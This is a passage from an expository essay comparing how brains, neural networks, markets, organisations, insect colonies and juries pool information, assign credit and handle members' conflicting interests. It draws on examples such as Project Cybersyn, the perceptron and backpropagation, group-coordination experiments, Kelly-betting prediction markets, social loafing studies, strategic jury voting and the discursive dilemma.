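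Prices can also mislead. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported on markets for a share that paid a dividend at the end of each trading period. A typical version had 15 periods and an average dividend of 24 cents, so the share was worth about $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment. Every trader knew this, yet in 14 of 22 markets the price rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Overpaying for a share can make sense if somebody else will pay even more, and the price then reflects what traders expect of each other. Bubbles were less likely when traders had experience, but they were still possible.

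A price can also be misleading when there is no bubble. If a factory pollutes a river and pays nothing for it, the price of its goods leaves out the cost to people downstream, and customers buy more than they would if the price included it.

### Layers and feedback in the brain

The brain also compresses the information it passes on. A human eye has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Cells at early stages of the visual cortex respond to simple features such as edges, and cells at later stages respond to whole objects such as faces. An engineer's report on a bridge is a summary in much the same sense.

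In Radner's tree, however, information flows only upwards, while the brain also has dense connections in the other direction. The part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye receives several times as many connections from the cortex as from the eye itself. A person's expectations can therefore influence how earlier stages process a blurred shape. This is useful when the evidence is ambiguous and the later stages have processed something similar before. A head office that did the same with sales figures would tell its shops what to count according to what it expected to sell, which would badly distort the accounts. Markets are closer to the brain than Radner's tree is, because traders respond to a price that their own trades have just changed.

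The brain has no chief executive either. Andersen quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the brain has no headquarters where everything comes together, and that many specialised circuits work in parallel, with shifting coalitions of them taking control in turn. Andersen thought that firms were more like this than their organisation charts suggest. John Akers, the head of IBM, had spent years trying to turn the company round from above, with little effect, and Andersen thought this was because employees had not changed their own habits. On this view, the main role of top managers is to personify the firm for everyone who deals with it.

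This seems to understate what managers can do. Andersen accepts that they have a disproportionate say in hiring and rewards, and a chief executive who can't change people's habits can still close their factory. No area of the brain has comparable power over the rest. Like a brain, a market has no chief executive, but its members only have to agree on the terms of each trade, whereas a brain has to choose a single direction for its whole body to move.

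### Beer's model in Chile

Stafford Beer based his model of the firm on the nervous system, but it does have somebody at the top. In Project Cybersyn, between 1971 and 1973, he and a Chilean team tried to apply the model to the industries that President Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) is a history of the project.

In the version for a Chilean enterprise, the plants formed the lowest of five levels. The second level, which Beer likened to a spinal cord, carried figures between the plants and up to a director of operations at the third. The fourth planned for the future, and the fifth, the chief executive, set the overall direction. The lower three levels were to handle daily business so that it would not overwhelm the upper two. Allende said "At last, the people" when Beer, explaining the model to him, reached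 the top level, which Beer had reserved for the president.

Beer believed that every system that can survive has these five levels and contains smaller systems built in the same way, from the nation down to the cell. The model is hard to test because anyone who looks for the five levels in an organisation can probably find them, and can always blame the organisation's troubles on any that are missing.

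The rule for passing on bad news was more specific. Engineers visited the plants and chose about five figures to monitor in each, such as the raw materials used or the share of workers absent. A computer compared the figures with their normal range. If one fell outside it, the warning was supposed to go only to that enterprise's manager at first, and to the next level if the problem lasted longer than an agreed time. The rule protects senior managers' attention in the way that Simon and Galbraith recommend. It also partly meets Hayek's objection to planners, because it leaves most decisions to people on the spot. But unlike a price, a warning that a textile mill is short of cotton cannot settle which other mill should give some up.

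In practice the system did not work like a nervous system. The team had time on a single mainframe, and the first one it used took more than 48 hours to produce results. Each enterprise sent its figures once a day, and Medina notes that the team was very frustrated at having to keep reminding managers to do so. By May 1973 the project covered 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries. The economic simulator never got past the experimental stage, and the control room never went into operation. The warning rule also seems rarely to have been followed. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the figures through the computer every afternoon and sent the results to the state development agency without notifying the enterprise managers.

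The government regularly used only one part of the system, a network of telex machines for sending typed messages. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that 400 of these machines had been in storage since the previous government bought them. In October 1972, some 40,000 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt, and command centres used the network to exchange about 2,000 messages a day about which roads were open and where fuel and food were needed. One official said the network made it possible to coordinate the 200 trucks whose drivers remained loyal. Medina (2012) reports in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that people inside and outside the project agreed that the network helped the government survive the strike. Afterwards, officials received daily production reports through the network, based on data that were several days old. They had previously waited six months for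 statistics.

This is good evidence that fast communication helps in a crisis, but it is little support for Beer's model, since telex machines would have been just as useful to a government that did not use the five levels. The model also did not cover much of what was going wrong. Cybersyn tracked production, while the country was suffering from inflation, hoarding and a lack of foreign credit. Fernando Flores, the engineer who had invited Beer to Chile, came to think that the system could not deal with problems on this scale.

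The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody can know how a finished version would have performed. One of the engineers who had modelled the textile factories was already doubtful, writing that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that managers accepted the work only as a means to "a more effective traditional management".

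## How groups learn from their results

A manager could learn from a warning like Cybersyn's that something had gone wrong, but not what to change. The same problem arises whenever an artificial neural network gives a wrong answer, and designers have had to find exact rules for solving it. In most of them, the network learns by changing its connection weights.

### Changing the connections

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. A common way of writing this is

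change in weight = η × x × y

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Hopfield's network stores its patterns by a version of this rule. But Hebb's rule takes no account of whether the result was any good. A driver who learned only in this way would take the same wrong turning more and more readily.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) learns from its mistakes. A trainer supplies the correct output t for each example, which is 1 for firing and 0 for staying silent. If the unit's actual output was y, each weight changes according to

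new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

and the threshold moves by η(t − y) in the opposite direction. After a correct answer, t − y is zero and nothing changes.

For example, a neuron with weights of 2, 2 and −3 for inputs A, B and C and a threshold of 3 fires for "A and B, without C". Suppose it should instead fire for "A, without C", whatever B does. When A alone is active, the sum is only 2, so the neuron wrongly stays silent and t − y = 1. With a learning rate of 1, the weight of A rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 2. The other two weights stay the same because their inputs were inactive. After this one correction, the neuron fires for A alone and for A with B, and stays silent for every other combination.

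Rosenblatt's rule always finds suitable weights if there are any, but for some tasks there are none. For example, no single neuron of this kind can fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold couldn't be negative, because the neuron must not fire when neither input is active. The sum of the weights would then exceed the threshold too, so the neuron would also fire when both inputs were active.

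Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output lets a network respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are active, and it then inhibits the output. However, the trainer knows only what the final output should be, not what the hidden unit should do. When a large network makes a mistake, any of thousands of hidden connections could be at fault. Credit assignment means working out which units or connections to credit or blame for a result, so that they can be adjusted.

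In artificial networks, the standard solution is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. It sends the error backwards through the same connections. Suppose the output is 0.2 too low, and one hidden unit excites the output with a weight of 3 while another inhibits it with a weight of −1. The first unit's correction is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it should have been more active. The second's is −0.2, so it should have been less active. The full calculation also allows for how steeply each unit responds to its input. The algorithm then uses these corrections to adjust each hidden unit's incoming weights and to calculate corrections for the layer before it.

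### How the brain might assign credit

Brains probably don't use exact backpropagation. According to *Local processors*, it is biologically implausible because it requires symmetric feedback pathways and has to carry errors across layers. In the example, the corrections have to travel back with the same weights of 3 and −1. A synapse transmits signals in only one direction, so the brain would need a separate return path with matching weights.

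A neuron might instead compute its error locally. Many cortical neurons receive signals from earlier stages on branches (dendrites) near the cell body, and feedback from later stages on more distant branches. If the feedback indicates what the cell should be doing, the mismatch between the two signals can guide changes at its synapses. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* tested a similar idea in a simulated network, where the error was the difference between excitation from later layers and inhibition from nearby cells. The network learned to adjust the right synapses across several layers. This shows that the idea can work in simulation, but doesn't establish that brains use it.

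In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for teaching signals in mice that learned to control a display with two intermingled sets of four or five neurons each. The two sets had opposite effects on the display. Because the researchers had chosen which neurons did what, they knew which ones should become more active. Signals in the dendrites differed in sign between the two sets, as expected if each neuron receives its own correction. This is some of the most direct evidence that the cortex can tailor feedback to single cells. But these neurons controlled the display directly, and assigning credit is harder when a cell's effects pass through many others.

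### The Stilwell Brain

The presenter Michael Stevens and the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith arranged more than 200 people into a network, the Stilwell Brain, that recognised digits for an episode of the online series *Mind Field*. Janssen's *A neural network of people* gives instructions for a classroom version with 17 people.

A group of people can identify a digit drawn across some of the eight squares of a small grid. Four people provide eight inputs, using each arm for one square and raising it if that square has a line in it. Behind them, four watchers each look at two particular arms and hold up a sheet of paper if both are raised. Eight more people, one for each digit from 1 to 8, look at these sheets, and the last person announces whose digit it is.

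The third and fourth watchers hold up their sheets for both a 2 and an 8, and the first watcher also does so for an 8. The person for 2 adds one if the third watcher's sheet is up, adds one if the fourth's is up, subtracts one if the first's is up, and responds if the total is above 1.5. The total is 2 for a 2 and 1 for an 8. The person for 8 adds one for each of these three watchers whose sheet is up and responds if the total is above 2.5.

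The demonstration shows that people can carry out a computation by following local rules, but the group learns nothing from it. Someone trained the network beforehand, and its weights and thresholds are fixed. If the group mistakes a 2 for an 8, the error may have come from an arm, a watcher or one of the people behind them, and the instructions give the group no way to find out which or to change the rules.

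People find it hard to follow even fixed rules. Eliasmith (2019), in *Mind Field S3 E3*, writes that the biggest challenge was making the model so simple that the participants "didn't mess it up by being too smart". Experiments in which people have to learn the rules themselves make use of that intelligence.

### Learning without talking

*Scaling Function Learning from Individuals to Groups* (Chubala, 2017) tested whether groups could learn when their members couldn't communicate. Ten students sat facing away from each other, each with a remote control. They received a target number, such as 5, and that many of them had to press one button while the rest pressed another. After each attempt, they found out only how far the group had missed, for example "two over". They repeated each target until they had hit it twice in a row or made 19 attempts.

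If seven people in a group of ten respond when the target is five, two of them should have held back, but nobody knows which two. This is a small credit assignment problem. Suppose the other three hold back again next time. If all seven hold back too, the group falls five short. If each of the seven instead holds back with probability 2/7, there is a 32 per cent chance that exactly two do and the group meets its target.

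Twenty groups practised the targets 3, 5, 7 and 9 in three blocks, and their errors shrank from block to block. For half of the groups, Chubala had secretly replaced these targets with 4, 5, 5 and 8. These groups improved too, so they were learning to hit targets that no member knew.

In a second experiment, groups of 16 trained on four targets and then had one attempt, without feedback, at every number from 1 to 15. On numbers they hadn't practised, they came closer than untrained groups. But they did not reliably improve on their own results from the first block of training, and most of their advantage over the untrained groups came from targets 1, 2 and 3. Untrained groups typically missed these by about six people, and groups that had trained on true targets by about two. Members may therefore have learned mainly to hold back when the number was small.

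The groups showed some sign of more specific learning. Those trained on true targets followed the true numbers much more closely than the altered ones, with average squared errors of about 4 and 8 respectively, although untrained groups tended to follow the altered numbers more closely.

Chubala then tested how well groups cope with damage. After training 30 groups of ten, the experimenter secretly stopped counting the responses of one, three or five members. Losing one or three made little difference, except at targets that required every remaining member to respond. Losing five made performance clearly worse. Chubala compares this with the psychologist Karl Lashley's experiments on rats that had learned a maze. The more of their cortex he removed, the more errors the rats made, but they did not lose the skill all at once.

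Part of this likeness would appear no matter how the groups stored what they had learned. When the target is 5, half of the members respond, so a group that loses one, three or five members has to replace on average 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 responders. Chubala accepts that this contributes to the result but argues that it can't explain all of it. The groups were also still receiving feedback, so they could learn again, whereas Hopfield's network completes a damaged pattern without new training.

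Much of these groups' knowledge consisted of their members' habits. Members most often reported repeating what they had done when the group last hit the same target. Many also kept their answer after a miss and waited for others to change. These strategies work as long as everyone cooperates, but one person who changes a correct answer can undo the success of the other nine. Unlike model neurons, people can do this on purpose, and Chubala excluded five groups in which somebody seemed to be doing so.

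Groups whose members reported similar strategies did better, but the same strategy can produce different roles. If everyone repeats what worked last time, those who responded to a 5 will keep responding, and the rest will keep holding back. The result therefore need not conflict with *Adaptive group coordination and role differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011), in which people submitted numbers that had to add up to a target, and groups did better when their members responded differently from each other. *Doing Your Own Thing, Together* (Goldstone, 2025) likewise attributes good coordination to members who become consistent in their own behaviour and different from the others.

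Feedback to the whole group becomes less useful as the group grows, because each member's adjustment is mixed up with more adjustments by others. Small groups generally outperformed large ones in an earlier version of the task, described in *Adaptive group coordination* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2009).

Chubala also simulated the groups as a simple neural network with one unit for each person. The network could learn a single target, but the weights that worked for a target of 3 did not work for 9, so learning one interfered with the other. A student, however, can remember to respond to 9 and not to 3. Groups and networks behaved alike in some ways, but this network did not explain how the groups learned.

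### Eight people, one cursor

Schmid and Braun (2020), in *Human group coordination in a sensorimotor task with neuron-like decision-making*, compared people with several models of learning. In each of four groups, eight students together steered a cursor to a target on a shared screen. Each player had one button that moved the cursor a small step in a fixed direction, and the eight directions were evenly spaced around a circle. Players did not know their own direction and could not communicate. They wore headphones or earplugs, and rain sounds and white noise covered the clicks. After every ten trials, the researchers shuffled the directions, so the players had to start learning again.

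At first, the cursor moved closer to the target half the time, as expected by chance. This rose to about 80 per cent as players worked out what their buttons did. Pooling the presses made the groups more accurate than their average member. Over the whole experiment, the groups moved the cursor closer 83 per cent of the time, while about 75 per cent of individual presses were in a helpful direction.

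The researchers simulated four kinds of player. The perceptron and the reinforcement learner, which comes to favour actions that have brought rewards, received feedback only on whether a press had moved the cursor closer to the target or further away. The other two had an internal model, which held a probability for each direction their button might move the cursor. They updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they watched the cursor move. The Bayesian player chose the best action given all the probabilities. The Thompson player, named after Thompson sampling, picked one direction at random, weighted by the probabilities, and acted as if it were correct.

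| Type of player | How often the cursor moved closer | Approximate presses before 70% of directions were learned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 50 |
| Bayesian | 84% | 50 |
| Thompson | 84% | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73% | 100 |
| Perceptron | 58% | 400 |

An internal model helps a player separate her own effect from everyone else's. Suppose she knows that her button points either right or left, and that the cursor goes the way it points on 70 per cent of her presses, because the others sometimes outweigh her. If the cursor moves right on seven of her presses and left on three, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that her button points right. If the next target is on the left, she already knows not to press.

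The result counts against a simple analogy between people and neurons. Each person in the experiment could only be on or off, yet people did not learn as a simple threshold unit does. The perceptron did much worse, even though the researchers had fitted its settings to human performance. Much of the group's learning seems to have happened inside its members, as each worked out what one button did.

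The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because the models without an internal model also had less information to learn from. Schmid and Braun give this as one reason those models were slow. Real neurons may also be more sophisticated than perceptrons. The researchers mention a theory that synapses estimate the hidden state of the neuron sending the signal, much as players estimate the hidden direction of their button. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people differ from perceptrons than that they differ from neurons.

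### Learning in organisations

Firms seldom get quick, clear feedback on their decisions. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March distinguished exploitation (refining what already works) from exploration (trying things whose value is unknown). Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to do too much of it.

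March simulated an organisation that had an official view of 30 facts and 50 members with their own beliefs about them. Members gradually adopted the official view, which moved towards the beliefs of members who were right more often than it was. Nobody found out which beliefs were right, so successful members could pass on their mistakes along with their knowledge. The organisation ended up knowing more when members adopted the official view slowly, because it had time to learn from their differences. When members conformed quickly, moderate turnover helped. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was more likely to be new to the organisation.

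Groups can also stop learning from results too early. Suppose a new method works 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. A firm that drops the new method if it fails the first time will reject it 40 per cent of the time, and will then get no results that could correct the mistake. Jerker Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

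Credit assignment is harder still when an action pays off only through later ones. Denrell, Christina Fang and Daniel Levinthal studied this in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (2004). In their simulations, an organisation learns the value of early steps by gradually passing credit back from later ones. For example, a firm's research might lead to a prototype, and the prototype to a product that earns 100. After each project, the firm moves the value it gives each step halfway towards the value the next step had before the project.

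| After project | Value of research | Value of prototype | Value of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |

If each project takes four years, the research department gets its first credit after twelve, by which time somebody may have closed it.

Denrell and colleagues found that even partial knowledge, such as a roundabout route to the goal, was very useful. But it was fragile, because a good first step helps little if the next person no longer knows what to do. Turnover could help March's organisation, but when members' knowledge had to fit together, it was therefore very harmful in the short term.

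Brains seem to pass credit back in a similar way. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) described monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine. These neurons respond at first to an unexpected drop of juice, and after training to the signal that predicts it. People can skip the intermediate steps, because an engineer can explain why a product depended on research done ten years earlier. But colleagues have to believe the explanation, and people have reasons to claim credit and evade blame.

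### Wealth as a weight

Betting markets avoid much of this difficulty because each bet has its own result, so nobody has to decide who deserved the credit. Bettors who judge well win money, which lets them stake more and so have more influence over the next price.

Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock worked out how well such a market learns in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). They assumed that people stake their money in proportion to their beliefs, a rule known as Kelly betting. Someone who thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening in effect puts 80 per cent of her wealth on "yes" and 20 per cent on "no". If wᵢ is each bettor's share of the total wealth and pᵢ is that bettor's probability for the event, the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens is

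price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If the event does happen, each bettor's share becomes

new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / price

This is Bayes' rule, with each bettor as a hypothesis and the bettor's share of wealth as that hypothesis's probability. The price therefore changes exactly as a Bayesian's forecast would.

Suppose Carla and David have £100 each. Carla gives each of a series of similar events an 80 per cent chance and David gives each 40 per cent, so the first market price is 0.60. If the first event happens, Carla has £133 and David £67, and the next price is 0.67. If eight of the first ten events happen, Carla ends up 2⁸/3², or about 28, times as rich as David, and the price is 0.79. The price is then close to Carla's estimate, although nobody identified her as the better forecaster.

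Such a market can never do much worse than its best member. If 100 bettors start equally rich, the probability that the market's prices imply for the actual series of results is at least a hundredth of the best bettor's. This maximum penalty does not grow with the number of events, so the average penalty per event shrinks as events accumulate.

Real bettors don't all follow the Kelly rule, and wealth can also come from luck or inheritance. The market can be slow to adapt when circumstances change, because people whose beliefs have only just become accurate may have little money left to bet. Cautious betting helps the market adapt. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that they then behave as if they had partly adopted the market's forecast. In their analysis, this also makes the price depend more on recent results.

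Wealth changes how much each belief counts, but it does not combine the evidence behind different beliefs. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two bettors each have an independent clue that raises its probability to 80 per cent. Together, the clues raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if each bettor relies only on their own clue, the price stays at 80 per cent however the wealth is divided, because it is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. A neuron adds its inputs, so with suitable weights it could respond more strongly to both clues than to either alone. The market can reach 94 per cent only if someone learns both clues or one bettor works out the other's clue from the price.

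## Members with aims of their own

A bettor with a good clue does best to keep it secret until she has placed her bets, although the market would forecast better if everyone knew it. Her interests therefore conflict with those of the other members. Neurons have no such reason to hold back a signal, because of the way bodies reproduce.

### Why cells and bees cooperate

Nearly all the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. A neuron has no offspring outside the body, so its genes can reach the next generation only through the copies in eggs or sperm. A gene that made neurons serve themselves at the body's expense would therefore reduce its own chances of spreading. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, applies this to how a body divides its resources between staying alive and reproducing. The same division is best for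 all the cells because they are genetically identical, so the choice creates no conflict between them. Conflicts arise when genes differ, as when a mutation lets one line of cells multiply at the expense of the rest and become a cancer.

Insect colonies are families rather than clones, so their members' interests can differ. In bees, ants and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, and a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Any given gene of hers has a 1 in 2 chance of being in her own son and a 1 in 4 chance of being in a son of the queen, her mother. Her genes would therefore spread faster if she laid eggs herself. But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of the other workers are half-sisters. If ten fathers contribute equally, another worker's son has on average a 15 per cent chance of carrying the gene. A worker's genes therefore spread better through the queen's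 sons than through other workers' sons, and workers eat each other's eggs. Bourke describes this "worker policing" as one of the main processes that keep colonies stable.

Workers would gain by raising full sisters rather than half-sisters as new queens, but they can't tell them apart well enough to do it, which can also prevent conflict. *Multicellularity in animals* points out that a sterile worker ant has little to gain by refusing to cooperate, because she cannot leave and found a working colony.

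### Bodies, colonies and cities

Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, propose near-unanimous cooperation among the parts as the defining trait of an organism. They measure cooperation and conflict on separate scales, because units that don't fight may simply not interact. Rating a group high or low on each scale gives four kinds of group.

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
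| Much cooperation | Organisms, such as a mouse or a honeybee colony | Societies, such as a city |
| Little cooperation | Simple groups | Competitors, such as lions and gazelles |

By this standard, the parts of an organism don't have to touch, be close relatives or even belong to the same species. For example, the bobtail squid and the bacteria that let it light up cooperate closely with little conflict. A city also needs a great deal of cooperation, but the two biologists consider it "far too full of conflicts" to be an organism, according to *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), Rice University's announcement of the research.

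Much of what makes human groups complicated, such as contracts, auditors and courts, exists because members' interests differ. Strassmann and Queller (2007) say in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that animal groups are also usually complex because their members work at cross-purposes. Social insects are the most obvious exception.

Since the 1990s, some scientists have suggested that people are becoming parts of a larger individual, as single cells once did. *Human societal development* describes this idea, which rests on the growing complexity of human society and its likeness to an organism. But Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism requires low conflict as well as high cooperation, and people can come to depend on each other more without quarrelling less.

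A group's place in the table can also change. *Contextual organismality* argues that such schemes tend to treat groups as static. When a honeybee colony raises several new queens, for example, the queens fight to the death, and then the colony cooperates again. Political parties in a coalition work together for years, then compete at the next election. A lifeboat crew may be closer to an organism during a storm than when its members negotiate their pay.

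### Free-riding

Members can harm a group without opposing its aims, by leaving the work to others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this problem gets worse as groups grow. Suppose a job costs the member who does it £10 and brings the group £30, which everyone shares equally. In a group of two, that member gets £15 back, so the job is worth doing. In a group of four, that member gets back only £7.50. If all four do the job once, each ends up £20 better off, but someone who leaves it to the other three gains £22.50. Four selfish people will therefore do nothing, although each would like the others to act.

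Unequal shares can solve the problem. If one of the four receives half of every benefit, she will do the job by herself, and the other three will get the rest without helping.

The same sum shows why a body's cells don't face this problem. When natural selection acts on relatives, a benefit to another individual counts in proportion to their relatedness r, which is 1 for identical cells, ½ for full siblings in most animals and 0 for strangers. If costs and benefits are now effects on reproduction rather than pounds, selection favours doing the job when

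b/n + r × b(n − 1)/n > c

where b is the benefit to the whole group, c the cost to the one who acts and n the size of the group. With b = 30, c = 10 and a group of 100, the left-hand side is 0.3 for strangers, about 15 for siblings and 30 for identical cells. For identical cells it stays at 30 however large the group becomes. A body can therefore have trillions of cells without tempting any of them to free-ride.

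Free-riding also affects how well animal groups process information. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which selfish groups detected fewer predators than cooperative ones.

### Ropes and shouting

People also make less effort in groups even when they gain almost nothing by slacking. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, recount an early study in which Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. Individuals averaged 63 kg, groups of three pulled 160 kg and groups of eight pulled 248 kg, only 49 per cent of what eight people could have pulled separately.

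Poor coordination might explain why groups pull a rope with less force than their members' combined solo strength, since people may pull at slightly different moments or in different directions. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues tested this by blindfolding people who were pulling alone and letting them believe that others were pulling too. People pulled at 90 per cent of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85 per cent when they believed they had two or more. Real groups of six achieved 78 per cent, so reduced effort accounted for about two-thirds of their loss. But people who were not pulling stood and watched, so the fewer the pullers, the larger the audience, and the difference may have come more from extra effort when alone than from slacking in groups.

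In the first experiment by Latané and colleagues, eight groups of six male students clapped and shouted as loudly as they could, alone or together. Pairs produced 71 per cent of the summed sound pressure of their members' solo efforts, groups of four 51 per cent and groups of six 40 per cent.

These figures would have been almost the same if none of the students had made less effort, because sound waves from different people partly cancel. The pressure from n equally loud people grows only with √n, so each person's apparent contribution falls to 1/√n of the solo level, which is 71 per cent for two people, 50 per cent for four and 41 per cent for six.

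The researchers knew that sound waves could cancel each other out, so they designed a second experiment to avoid the problem. Students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they couldn't tell who else was making a noise. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too. The number of people present stayed the same. Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing* reports that students shouted at 82 per cent of their solo level when they believed they had one partner and at 74 per cent when they believed they had five. This is much better evidence of what the researchers called social loafing, and the loss is about a quarter rather than the 60 per cent in the first experiment.

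### Voting against one's own evidence

People who want exactly the same result may still have a reason to misreport what they know. The jury theorem assumes that everyone votes for the answer they believe is right. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this may not be rational for everyone, even when all the voters want the group to choose correctly.

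Suppose three inspectors vote on whether a dam has a crack, without talking first, and the majority decides. Before they inspect it, the chance of a crack is 50 per cent. Each inspector has a 40 per cent chance of spotting a crack if there is one, and nobody sees a crack that isn't there. An inspector who finds nothing should put the chance of a crack at 37.5 per cent, so her honest vote is "no crack". But her vote changes the result only if the other two disagree. If they are voting honestly, one of them must have seen a crack, so she should vote "crack" although she saw nothing.

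If all three reasoned this way, they would report a crack every time. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, one inspector always votes "crack" and the other two vote honestly. The group then finds 64 per cent of cracks, compared with 35 per cent when all three are honest, and still gives no false alarms. The fixed vote in effect lowers the threshold, so that one sighting by either of the other two is enough. A neural network could learn a lower threshold without its units reasoning about one another.

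Strategic voting is not necessarily bad for a group. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) shows that jury theorems for honest voters carry over to strategic voters who share the same aim. If a combination of strategies is the best possible for the group, no voter can improve the result by changing their own strategy, so the combination is an equilibrium.

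Some voting rules work badly when voters are strategic. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, examined juries that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, each of six jurors has an independent clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the jurors consider wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad. A juror whose clue points to innocence can change the result only if the other five vote to convict. If those five voted according to their clues, the odds of guilt are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Her own clue lowers the odds to about 30 to 1, so she should still vote to convict.

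If every juror voted to convict whatever their clue, the votes would give no information about guilt. In the equilibrium, jurors whose clue points to innocence vote to convict 65 per cent of the time. At that rate, the other five jurors' votes to convict are just enough evidence of guilt to offset such a juror's own clue.

| Rule for six jurors | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
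|---|---|---|
| Four votes convict, honest jurors | 7% | 26% |
| Six votes convict, honest jurors | 0.1% | 88% |
| Six votes convict, strategic jurors | 19% | 48% |

With strategic jurors, the unanimity rule leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than the four-vote rule. Larger juries can also convict innocent defendants more often. Under the same assumptions, a jury that must be unanimous convicts 14 per cent of innocent defendants if it has three members and 21 per cent if it has twelve.

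Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested these predictions with groups of three and six people, each of whom drew a coloured ball as private evidence. Under the unanimity rule, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own ball pointed to innocence. Yet the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

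The researchers could account for both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better vote but sometimes make mistakes. One mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a unanimous conviction. Suppose each of the six jurors in the example casts the opposite of the intended vote 15 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Convictions of the innocent fall from 19 to 10 per cent under unanimity and rise from 7 to 13 per cent under the four-vote rule.

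Participants in this experiment knew the exact probabilities, which real jurors never do. But in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) found that people also voted strategically when they weren't told how reliable their evidence was.

Discussion is a bigger difference. Feddersen said in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that the voting rule would not matter if jurors told each other everything before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication to the model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. With either addition, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. The case against unanimous juries is therefore weak, but the problem remains for groups whose members vote without talking or don't trust each other.

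### Three judges and two questions

A group can also reach inconsistent conclusions even when all its members are honest and reason perfectly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
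| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the court votes only on the conclusion and loses if it votes only on the premises. Legal scholars had called this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that gives reasons for its decisions can face it.

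Suppose three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the purchase, even though a majority of two to one thinks each condition is met.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a method that turns the members' judgements into judgements of the group and meets three conditions:

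- **Universal domain.** The method works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It matters how many members hold a view, but not which ones.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also required the group's judgements to be rational, meaning that the group must accept each proposition or its negation, never accept both, and accept whatever follows logically from what it has accepted. The theorem is that no method can satisfy all these requirements if at least two people judge at least two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction ("they are not both true").

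The court example shows why this is so for three people. Two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "the defendant broke it" and two accept "these are not both true". Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three propositions alike. If two votes are enough, it accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, it rejects all three. But rejecting "these are not both true" means accepting that both are true, which contradicts the court's other two rejections.

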